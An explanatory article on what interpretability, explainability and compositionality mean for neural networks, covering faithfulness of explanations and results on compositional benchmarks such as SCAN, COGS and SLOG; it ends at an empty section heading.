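# Interpretability, explainability and compositional generalisation in neural networks: what the terms mean and how they are tested

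## What interpretability, explainability and compositionality mean

Researchers study interpretability, explainability and compositionality to learn how neural networks behave and how far people can rely on them. Interpretability and explainability concern whether a person can find out how a network works and why it gave a particular answer. Compositionality concerns how a whole depends on its parts, and researchers want to know whether a network that has learned some parts can handle a new combination of them. All three bear on robustness, which is how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from those in its training. Researchers disagree about what nearly all of these terms mean.

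### Networks, training and shortcuts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its input, such as a photograph, is represented as a list of numbers. Simple units each take a weighted sum of the numbers they receive, apply a threshold or some other nonlinear step, and pass the result to the next layer of units. The last layer produces an output such as "cow" or "no cow". The whole function can be written as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is all the weights. Training searches for values of θ that make the outputs match the right answers on a set of examples, the training data. A computer measures the error, slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. Nobody writes down the rule that the network ends up computing, and the finished function is far too big to read. ResNet, a popular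 image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations for a single picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018).

Engineers check a trained network on test data, which are examples that were not used in training. Usually they split one collection of examples at random, so the training and test examples come from the same source and have similar patterns. A good test score then shows that the network can handle similar examples. It shows much less about how the network will perform under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the network receives later. *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, uses an international standard's definition of robustness, the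 ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under a variety ...".

Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass and almost no picture without a cow shows grass. The network can classify nearly all of them correctly by detecting grass, and it will then do well on the test photographs too, because they come from the same collection. But it will label a cow on a beach "no cow" and an empty meadow "cow". Grass is a shortcut here, a pattern that gives right answers in training but is not the intended rule.

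The cow example is invented, but the problem is real. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts the case of a medical model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have received less of the care that had kept them alive, and the pattern would have stopped being true. Testing the model on a random sample of patients from the same records could not have exposed the mistake, because the pattern held for them too.

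Much of the recent evidence concerns one design of network, the transformer, which dates from 2017. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, describe how it works on text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A mechanism called attention then moves information between positions in the text. From the vector at each position the network computes a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information the position needs, the key encodes what information it has to offer, and the value is the content that travels if the two match. The formula is

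Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values for all positions and d is the length of the vectors. The product QKᵀ measures how well each query matches each key, the softmax turns those matches into weights that add up to one, and the output at each position is an average of the values under those weights. No engineer decides what the queries and keys should pick out; that emerges in training. A large language model is a network, nowadays nearly always a transformer, that has learned to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. ChatGPT runs on models of this kind.

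### The terms, applied to the cow classifier

In one common sense, interpretability is how well a person can understand how a model works from its structure or internals. If the cow classifier were a list of three if-then rules, and one of them read "if the lower half of the picture is mostly green, answer cow", anyone could see the problem, but nobody can see it by looking at 50 million weights.

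Explainability commonly means how well a person can be given the reasons for a model's output, usually after the fact. A separate method produces the explanation without changing the network. The explanation is often an attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. For images, researchers draw these scores as a saliency map, which shows which regions mattered. If the map for a photograph of a cow highlights the meadow but not the cow, the user has found the shortcut the model uses, provided the map is accurate.

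Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. The cow on the beach is an example if the training photographs included cows and beaches, but never both in the same photograph.

### Rival uses of interpretability and explainability

Many authors treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in their natural language processing paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, state in a footnote that they use the terms interchangeably. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, explain the difference but then use the terms interchangeably, as they say most of the literature does.

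Practitioners don't agree on the terms either. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 specialists, most of them in industry and the rest at universities, between December 2023 and September 2024. Seven treated the words as interchangeable. Ten said that explainability concerns the reasons for a model's output, regardless of its internal workings, and ten said that interpretability concerns the model itself, including its internals. At least two of the seven who treated the words as interchangeable must also have tied explainability to outputs, since the two counts add up to more than 15. The sample is small (the team approached 94 experts), so these fractions are not reliable estimates for the whole field. The participants from industry used the terms more consistently than the academic researchers did.

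An official NIST document defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, which answers "how" the system reached a decision. It defines interpretability as the meaning of the output in the context of the system's purpose, which answers "why". These definitions are close to the reverse of what most of the interviewees said. Under them, a diagram of the cow classifier's wiring belongs to explainability, while the remark that it answered "cow" because of the grass belongs to interpretability. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI for "super intelligence"), a draft successor to that document, for public comment.

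Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers on the subject, set out three conflicting published distinctions between explainability and interpretability, and added their own. They say explainability supplies insights to a particular audience for a particular need. Interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience already knows, so it depends on the explanation and the reader rather than on the model.

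Lipton argues that "interpretability" has no agreed technical meaning because people want several different things from it: grounds for trust, clues about causes in the world, assurance that a model will transfer to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, or evidence that decisions are fair. A score on test data is not enough to provide any of these. The methods also differ. A model can be transparent in the sense that a person could step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, that each of its parts has an intuitive meaning, or only that mathematicians understand the training procedure and can prove where it ends up. A model that is opaque in all these ways can still come with explanations after the fact. Human beings belong to this last group, since they give reasons for their decisions even though nobody can read the mechanism off their brains.

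In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes models that people can understand by design from black boxes that come with a second model, added afterwards to explain them. She wants courts and hospitals to avoid black boxes wherever possible. She defines an interpretable model as one whose makers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain. No more specific definition would suit every field, because a constraint that helps in one may be pointless in another.

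Rudin's central argument is that explanations added to a black-box model "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model completely would be the model itself, and the black box would be unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and even if it matches nearly all the model's predictions, it can misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin's example is recidivism prediction, which forecasts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly, but race correlates with both in the available data. A substitute model could therefore reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule as an explanation would wrongly believe that the original model used race explicitly. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in its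 analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use.

Rudin rejects the usual claim that black boxes are more accurate than interpretable models, at least for data whose features are already meaningful. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. These are good examples, but they use tables of meaningful features, unlike images, whose individual pixels are not meaningful. Mumuni and Mumuni still report that accuracy tends to fall as interpretability rises on complex problems, and practitioners interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues complained of the same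 trade-off.

The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for an explanation that serves as a simplified stand-in for a whole model. But a statement about a single output, such as "the grass drove this answer", can be true without reproducing the rest of the network.

Calling a model "interpretable by design" doesn't guarantee that people can understand it. Lipton points out that a rule list can be so long, or a decision tree so deep, that a compact neural network is easier to follow. Jacovi and Goldberg add that claims of inherent interpretability must be verified. Their example is attention. Researchers had taken attention weights to be a built-in explanation of what a network uses, but later work cast doubt on that. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that interpretability and explainability complement each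 other, since even a fully readable model leaves things out. Leblanc gives the example of Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look completely different on a graph but have almost the same regression line. Someone who has only the line can understand it fully and still be unable to tell which dataset it came from.

Gilpin and colleagues hold that an explanation should be both interpretable and complete, although these aims conflict. An interpretable explanation is simple enough for its user and uses vocabulary the user knows. A complete one describes the system accurately enough for people to anticipate its behaviour in many situations. Printing every weight and operation gives a perfectly complete explanation that nobody can use. They call a model explainable only when its explanation goes some way towards both aims, so explainable models are interpretable, but the reverse is not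 always true. They also think it unethical to win users' trust with a simplified description whose limits the users cannot understand.

The philosophers of science Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable. On one standard account, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. A longer deduction may be harder to understand, but it still explains the event. On their view, interpretation means turning an explanation into another that people find easier to follow. This removes the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability but moves the difficulty to interpretation. The owner of the cow classifier still wants a short explanation and wants to know whether it is true.

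### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have one without the other. If a network identifies cows by the grass around them, a saliency map that outlines the cow is plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlights the grass is faithful, even though it looks like a malfunction.

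An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. A judge who sees a risk score with a sensible-looking explanation may take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning and sentence accordingly. Such explanations are also easy to produce. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote, then attached to a model, will produce fluent reasons that may have no connection to what the model computed. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

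Asking people whether an explanation looks good therefore cannot test its faithfulness, because people who need the explanation don't already know how the model works. Comparing explanations with the words or regions that human annotators marked as important doesn't test faithfulness either, because it measures agreement with what the model should have used. Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its outputs.

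Testing faithfulness without human judgement requires some assumption about what a model's reasoning is. Jacovi and Goldberg find three such assumptions in the literature and endorse none outright. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. All three are open to question. For example, a classifier that detects grass and one that detects cows agree on every photograph of a cow in a meadow, so agreement on a limited set of pictures is not enough to establish the same reasoning.

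Any readable explanation loses information, so a search for cases where it is unfaithful will nearly always succeed. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, and that researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs.

### Three senses of compositionality

According to the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Philosophers call this Frege's Principle, after the logician Gottlob Frege, although according to Russin and colleagues, Frege never stated it explicitly and his former student Rudolf Carnap was the first to do so. In this sense, compositionality is a property of a language or a task. For example, arithmetic is compositional because the value of (2 + 3) × 4 depends only on the numerals, the operations and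 the brackets.

A person can speak a compositional language without working out the meaning of its sentences from their parts. The philosopher Gareth Evans illustrated this with a toy language of ten names and ten predicates, which form 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and the rule for joining them, while another might have memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Both would understand all 100 sentences correctly, so testing them on sentences from the language could not tell them apart.

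Evans's solution was to extend the language by teaching both speakers one sentence with a new name, such as Fz, and then checking whether they understand Gz and Hz. The speaker who knows the words and a rule for combining them can work out the new sentences, but the one who memorised whole sentences cannot. This test treats compositionality as a property of behaviour. Researchers test neural networks in the same way, by leaving certain combinations out of the training data and asking for them afterwards.

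Compositionality can also describe the internal representations of a speaker or a network. In this sense, a system is compositional if it has separate, reusable internal states for the parts of what it represents and combines them to produce an answer. Behaviour is only indirect evidence of this. Suppose a network has to name the animal and the place in a photograph, and it gets cows on beaches right although no training photograph showed the two together. It may have one internal component for animals and another for places, or it may represent the two together in a way that happens to give the right answers on the combinations the researchers tried.

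### Why robustness research brings the terms together

New combinations are one kind of distribution shift. In the training photographs, cows and beaches both have a probability above zero, but the probability of the two together is zero until the later data. Every part is familiar and only the joint distribution has changed, so the experimenter knows exactly what is new. This makes the shift unusually easy to isolate and study. Blurred photographs and animals absent from the training data are also distribution shifts, but success with new combinations is little evidence that a network can handle them.

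A model that relies on a shortcut passes its ordinary test, and a test on new combinations catches the shortcut only if somebody thinks of the right combination. An explanation might reveal it beforehand, on an ordinary picture of a cow in a field. Mumuni and Mumuni list this among the benefits of explanation methods and use the common name for the problem, Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. The explanation must be faithful to the model, because a plausible map that outlines the cow would reassure the owner of a classifier that relies on the field. Even a correct explanation does not repair the model by itself. Leblanc observes that understanding a model clarifies its limits but does not guarantee that it is robust.

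### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The debate over whether neural networks can be compositional is older than the networks now in use. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture", which attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. They based their attack on two features of human thought, productivity and systematicity. Productivity is the ability to handle inputs longer or more deeply nested than any seen before. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules in new ways, so that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".

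This is easy to explain in a classical symbolic system, which stores the parts as separate symbols and applies rules to them, because both sentences use the same parts and the same rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network without such structure has to master each sentence separately, so it could master one and fail on the other. Russin and colleagues reconstruct the challenge as a dilemma. Either networks fail to match human systematicity and productivity, which makes them bad models of the mind, or they succeed only by implementing a symbolic system, and we learn nothing new about thinking from them.

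Connectionists had several replies. Paul Smolensky built networks that use one vector for a role, such as the lover, and another for whatever fills it, such as John, and bind the two with a mathematical operation called the tensor product. The vectors for John and Mary can then swap roles, and the network has internal parts without copying the classical design. Robert Hadley objected that one could also program a symbolic system to be unsystematic, so it is too much to demand that an architecture guarantee systematicity. David Chalmers argued that the case against neural networks, if it worked, would also show that symbolic systems lack systematicity whenever they run on a network. Everyone accepts that a neural network can implement a symbolic system, and the argument that networks must fail relies on basic features which those implementations share.

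Chalmers's reply seems to refute the claim that networks cannot, even in principle, be systematic. It does not refute the weaker claim that networks trained on examples in the ordinary way tend not to become systematic, which experiments can test. Russin and colleagues therefore treat the predicted failure as a question about behaviour. Assessing the charge that a systematic network merely implements a symbolic system requires looking inside the network and agreeing on what counts as a symbolic system. They report that standard networks do very well when training and test examples are split at random, but much worse when the test consists of combinations held out of training. They also find that some newer designs and training methods close much of that gap, and they judge that today's networks have plausibly overcome the predicted failure.

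## Tests that hold out combinations in generated languages

To test compositional generalisation under controlled conditions, researchers usually invent a small language, keep part of it out of the training data, and test the network on that part. They write a grammar that defines the possible inputs and rules that determine the correct output for each one, then use a program to generate thousands of examples. The training set must include examples of every word and rule, so that anyone who had worked out the rules could answer the test questions. Accuracy on an ordinary random test set is called the in-distribution score. An output is a sequence of symbols and normally counts as correct only if the whole sequence matches, so guessing produces a score of almost zero.

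Ordinary text doesn't allow this much control. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network trained on natural language might fail because the text did too little to make it learn the rules, or succeed through memorisation and rough heuristics.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a language of navigation commands. The network receives a command made from a vocabulary of 13 words and has to produce the matching sequence from six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). These are the main rules, with "jump" and "left" standing in for the other verbs and for "right":

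| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| turn left | LTURN |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around left | LTURN JUMP, four times over |
| X twice, X thrice | the actions for X, two or three times |
| X and Y | the actions for X, then those for Y |
| X after Y | the actions for Y, then those for X |

The command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" splits at "and". The first half translates to LTURN LTURN JUMP and the second to WALK WALK WALK, and the two outputs are joined in that order. "Jump opposite left after walk around left" also splits in two, but "after" reverses the order, so the translation is LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK followed by LTURN LTURN JUMP. A command can contain at most one "and" or "after", which keeps the language finite, at 20,910 commands.

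Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the usual design for text before the transformer. One network updates a vector after each word of the command, and a second starts from the final vector and produces the actions one at a time. They tried 180 configurations, including versions with attention, and trained each about five times.

Trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest, the best configuration got 99.8% right. One of the strongest configurations still reached about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands, although even that small training set contained nearly all the simple phrases in the test commands, and only the way they were joined was new.

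The length split tests productivity. The training set contained all the commands that need up to 22 actions, and the test set contained the rest, which need 24 to 48. "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" belongs in the test set because it needs 25 actions, 16 for the part before "and" and nine for the part after. The best configuration got 20.8% of the test commands right, mostly those with the shortest action sequences. Some of the errors came from ending the sequence at the wrong point, and accuracy rose to 60.2% when Lake and Baroni forced the network to produce a sequence of the right length.

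The "add jump" split is close to Evans's test of the speaker who learns one sentence with a new name. In training, the network saw every command for the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left", but it saw "jump" only on its own, in about a tenth of all presentations. It then had to carry out "jump twice" and the other combinations with "jump". The best configuration got 1.2% of them right. When Lake and Baroni did the same with "turn left", accuracy was 90.3%. They think this is because the action LTURN also occurred in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump".

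The network's vector for "jump" was also isolated. The vectors for "run" and "look" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" scored only 0.15. Adding combined commands to the training set raised accuracy gradually, to 38.3% with eight commands and 88.4% with 32, whereas a learner that had the rule for "twice" and knew that "jump" was a verb would not need that many examples.

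Even a network that got 90% on the "turn left" test failed oddly, since it could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

### Two early objections to SCAN

Lake and Baroni themselves raised one objection, with João Loula, in *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018). "Add jump" may test how quickly a network can learn a new word rather than whether it can combine words it knows well. They therefore designed splits in which every word was thoroughly familiar, and used the recurrent network that had performed best overall in the original study.

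The network got 98.4% of commands containing "jump around right" correct when training left out only those commands and kept others such as "walk around right". Accuracy fell to 2.5% when training left out "around right" with every verb, even though the network had seen "around left" and plain "right" with all the verbs. For "opposite right", a similar combination with a shorter output, accuracy was 47.6%. Long outputs can't fully explain these failures, because the network was also only 23.5% accurate when it had to work out plain "jump right" or "walk right" from longer phrases.

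The network extended "around right" to "jump" almost perfectly once the training set included the phrase with just one other verb, in all of the roughly 1,100 commands containing "look around right". It could apply a phrase it had been trained on to another verb, but it could not build that phrase from "around" and "right". The objection was fair, and the new splits strengthened the case against these networks.

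Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, questioned the high scores instead. SCAN commands translate almost phrase by phrase, so a network can do well by converting each piece of the command in order, without keeping track of what it has already produced. To test this, they removed the connections that feed each output into the next step. The networks still scored 100% on the random split, and they did better on the "turn left" split than networks with the connections. On that split, one common type of recurrent network with attention scored 90.8% without the connections and 59.1% with them.

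Bastings and colleagues then reversed the task in NACS (SCAN backwards), where the network receives the actions and has to produce a command that would lead to them. This requires some memory of the output so far. For example, the network must continue with "and" if it described the earlier actions first, but with "after" if it began with the later ones. On the random split of NACS, the intact network scored 99.8% and the damaged one 51.2%. On the "jump" split, the intact network scored 12.5% in SCAN and zero in NACS.

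So a high SCAN score is weak evidence that a network has learned to compose, because a much simpler strategy can produce one. The low scores are still failures, but this suggests that they depended on how the networks were set up. Lake and Baroni had also taught a translation network the invented adjective "daxy" in the sentence "I am daxy", and it correctly translated into French only one of eight new sentences containing the word. Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with attention and a different training procedure and got 70.8%.

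### Five tests of compositionality

Hupkes and colleagues argued that researchers disagreed about whether networks were compositional partly because they were testing different things. They separated five properties and tested each on a generated language called PCFG SET, whose inputs are instructions for editing strings of letters. The correct output for "append swap F G H , repeat I J" is H G F I J I J: swapping the first and last letters of F G H gives H G F, repeating I J gives I J I J, and "append" joins the two. These instructions can nest to any depth, unlike SCAN commands, and Hupkes and colleagues matched their lengths and depths to those of English sentences.

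They compared a recurrent network with attention (an LSTM), a transformer, and a convolutional network, which builds up its representation from small windows of neighbouring words. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of outputs that are completely correct. "Consistency" is the share of cases in which a network gives the same output, right or wrong, for two inputs with the same meaning.

| Test | Measure | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
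|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | accuracy | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | accuracy | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | accuracy | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, synonyms equally common | consistency | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, synonym seen only in simple inputs | consistency | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | consistency | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | peak share of exceptions answered by the rule | 68% | 79% | 88% |

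To test systematicity, Hupkes and colleagues left four pairs of neighbouring functions, such as "swap repeat", out of the training set but kept each function in other combinations. All three networks did much worse on this test than on the ordinary one, which surprised the researchers because the ordinary test also requires a network to recombine functions and strings. They suggest that the networks had learned some frequent pairs of functions as single units, which works well only for pairs that appear in training.

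The productivity test trained the networks on inputs with up to eight functions and tested them on inputs with at least nine. Long inputs offer more chances to make a mistake, so a low score alone would not show that the unfamiliar length caused the errors. Hupkes and colleagues therefore compared these networks with others that had seen some long inputs in training, and the others did better at nearly every length. Ending the output too early explained only 22% of the LSTM's errors, 6% of the convolutional network's and 8% of the transformer's.

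Substitutivity means that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged. The experimenters invented synonyms for four functions, for instance a second word for "swap". In one version, the two words were equally common and appeared in similar inputs. In the harder version, the new word appeared only in inputs with a single function, and the transformer did far better than the other models. But two outputs can match because both are correct. When at least one was wrong, even the transformer's outputs matched only 34% of the time, so it had probably learned both words well without fully treating them as equivalent.

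Localism concerns whether a network computes the smallest parts of an instruction first. In "echo append C , prepend B , A", the innermost part, "prepend B , A", gives A B. Appending that to C gives C A B, and "echo" repeats the last letter to give C A B B. Hupkes and colleagues made each network compute such steps one at a time, fed each answer into the next step, and compared the final result with the network's answer to the whole instruction. The two often differed, mainly because intermediate strings could grow longer than five letters, the maximum length any function had received in training. A network could answer "reverse echo A B C D E" but fail on "reverse A B C D E E", which has the same answer. The LSTM's accuracy dropped to zero on strings longer than five letters. It seems to have learned to reverse only strings of particular lengths.

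The overgeneralisation test measures errors during training that resemble a child's "goed" for "went". Hupkes and colleagues gave four pairs of functions an irregular meaning. For example, "reverse echo A B C" should give C C B A, but the training data gave A B C C. When such exceptions were very rare (0.1% of the occurrences of the rarer function in the pair), every network went through a phase of giving the regular answer to most of them, although it had never seen that answer for that pair. This is good evidence that the networks had learned a rule. More overgeneralisation isn't necessarily better, because a good learner should eventually learn the exceptions too. The transformer and the convolutional network gradually did, while the LSTM often abandoned the rule without learning the exception.

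The same network can therefore look compositional on one test and not on another. The transformer did best on most of the tests, but the convolutional network, which is built from local operations, did best on localism. Hupkes and colleagues warn against treating the results as general facts about the three designs, because they trained each with only one standard set of choices.

### COGS

SCAN and PCFG SET look very little like human language. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) comes closer with semantic parsing, a task in which the network translates an English sentence into a logical form, a formula that expresses the sentence's meaning. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an event of smiling done by x₁. The subscripts are the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from zero.

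The training set has 24,155 examples, and the generalisation set has 1,000 examples for each of 21 kinds of gap between training and test. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it has not appeared before. For example, "hedgehog" is only ever a subject in training, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three are structural, meaning that the sentence structure itself is new. In one of them, training includes phrases like "the cake on the plate" as objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), and the test uses such phrases as subjects ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two require deeper nesting, either of clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that...") or of phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table..."). Training sentences have a nesting depth of up to 2, and test sentences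 have depths from 3 to 12.

Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two kinds of LSTM from scratch. All three scored between 96% and 99% on in-distribution examples. On the generalisation set, the transformer averaged 35%, the ordinary LSTM 32%, and the LSTM that processes sentences in both directions 16%. All three scored at or near zero on the structural cases. A transformer five times larger did no better. Showing each critical word in 100 training examples instead of one helped all three networks, but only on the lexical cases.

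### How training choices changed the scores

*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that some of these failures came from ordinary training choices. One was early stopping, the common practice of ending training when performance on a separate in-distribution sample stops improving. On COGS, networks quickly reach 100% on that sample, but their accuracy on new combinations can keep rising for a long time afterwards. Switching off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's own code, with no other changes, raised the transformer's generalisation score from 35% to 65%. A few more adjustments, such as scaling the vectors that represent words and positions differently, raised it to 81%. The original setup was also sensitive to the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing the seed from 1 to 2 gave a final accuracy of 2.5%.

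On PCFG SET, longer training alone raised the transformer's systematicity score from 72% to 87% and its productivity score from 50% to 65%. Csordás and colleagues then used a transformer with two changes. It applies the same weights in every layer, so it can reuse an operation at any stage, and it represents the distance between words instead of numbering their positions from the start. This version scored 96% on systematicity and 85% on productivity.

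Representing distance also helped on SCAN's length split, where transformers with numbered positions tend to learn the positions at which training sequences ended. The modified transformer got 100% of the longer sequences right when the training set included sequences of up to 26 actions, but only 20% at the original limit of 22. About 80% of the test set for the 22-action split consists of combinations that are missing from training, so that split tests new combinations as well as length. On CFQ, a benchmark that uses a measure called compound divergence to make training and test combinations differ, the changes raised the average score only from 19% to 20%.

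The early papers had thus measured particular training recipes as much as types of network. A score of 35% on COGS did not establish what transformers could learn from those examples, and Hupkes and colleagues were right to be cautious about their own comparison. Researchers could not tell good recipes from bad ones by their in-distribution scores, which were nearly identical. But if they choose a recipe by its score on the held-out combinations, the test is no longer entirely new to them. Csordás and colleagues had to examine those combinations to discover the problem with early stopping, and they recommend that each benchmark provide two separate sets of new combinations, one for development and one for the final test.

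Even with better training, the 81% model scored zero on all three structural cases and 95% on the lexical ones, as Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) report in *ReCOGS*. The overall score is still about 81% because 18 of the 21 cases are lexical. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates, a much weaker ability than building a new structure.

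Wu and colleagues also found that the notation in COGS caused some of the errors. COGS writes every variable as an "x", an underscore and a number, and in the training formulas a comma is followed by "x" about ten times as often as by the most common name, Emma. A network can therefore learn to write "x" where a name belongs. Removing the redundant "x" and underscore raised a transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% on sentences such as "James rolled Paula", where "Paula" had appeared in training only as a word on its own. The structural cases had other problems, since deeper sentences are also longer and variable numbers depend on word position. Rewriting the formulas without changing their meaning allowed even basic networks to make some progress on these cases. Wu and colleagues' revised benchmark, ReCOGS, remained very hard, so the notation explained only part of the difficulty.

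### SLOG and new sentence structures

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on the part of COGS that networks had failed. It has 17 structural cases, 14 of them new, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Some put a relative clause in a new position. For example, training includes "Noah saw the cat that froze", and the test includes "The cat that froze smiled". Others use new kinds of question, such as "What did Emma say that the cat found?", when training has only simple questions and the corresponding statements. The training set also contains phrases like "the cat on the table" by themselves, so that training includes some inputs with modifiers near the start.

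The best transformer scored 40.6% overall, even though two of those tested, T5 and LLaMA, were pretrained language models. AM-Parser, which uses a network to assign a type to each word and hand-written rules to combine the types, scored 70.8%. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) similarly found that systems that build an explicit tree learned the structural cases in COGS quite easily.

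SLOG's training set includes nesting depths 0 to 2 and 4. It tests depth 3, which falls within that range, separately from depths 5 to 12, which go beyond it. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) compares the scores for the two cases. On nested phrases like "the ball in the bottle on the table", a transformer trained from scratch scored 98.7% at depth 3 but 13.1% at the greater depths. On clauses nested in the middle of other clauses, it scored zero even at depth 3.

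Built-in rules guarantee generalisation only to constructions the rules can express. AM-Parser was almost perfect for every depth and type of nesting, but it scored zero on the construction in "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", which its rules cannot express.

### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Scores from 2018 to 2023 are now mainly of historical interest as measures of what networks can do. Specialised methods have come close to solving SCAN and COGS, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that they need either extra generated training data or major changes to the network that nobody has shown to work at scale beyond such benchmarks. One of these methods, the MIRAGE system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), gets 99.6% on SCAN without training on SCAN examples. But it receives a specification of the grammar,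 so the score shows that it can apply rules but doesn't test whether it could discover them. In the same experiments, ordinary transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer sequences and new templates.

Researchers still use both benchmarks to compare training methods. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), for example, compares training on correct answers with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outputs it produces.

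*On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) calls SLOG the current standard test for new structures. SLOG is still far from solved, and AM-Parser's 70.8% remained the highest overall score in Wei's comparison. Wei's own system scored 67.3% with rules of combination that it learned from data, although its training targets came from a grammar with 24 hand-chosen types. It got 11 of the 17 cases completely right. On questions containing modified nouns it scored 41.4%, because it correctly parsed all 414 questions of some types, such as "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", and none of the 586 that asked about the object of an active verb. Wei blames the failures on a training set with no questions, but this cannot be right as stated, because the training set that Li and colleagues describe includes "What did Emma see?".

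## Tests that measure the gap between training and test combinations

SCAN, COGS and SLOG hold out combinations that were chosen by hand. This makes a failure easy to describe, but it gives no way to compare one split with another, and a hand-picked split can change several things at once, such as the combinations and the length of the answers. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) instead calculates how much the combinations in a training set differ from those in a test set, and builds splits with a chosen amount of difference.

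### Atoms, compounds and divergence

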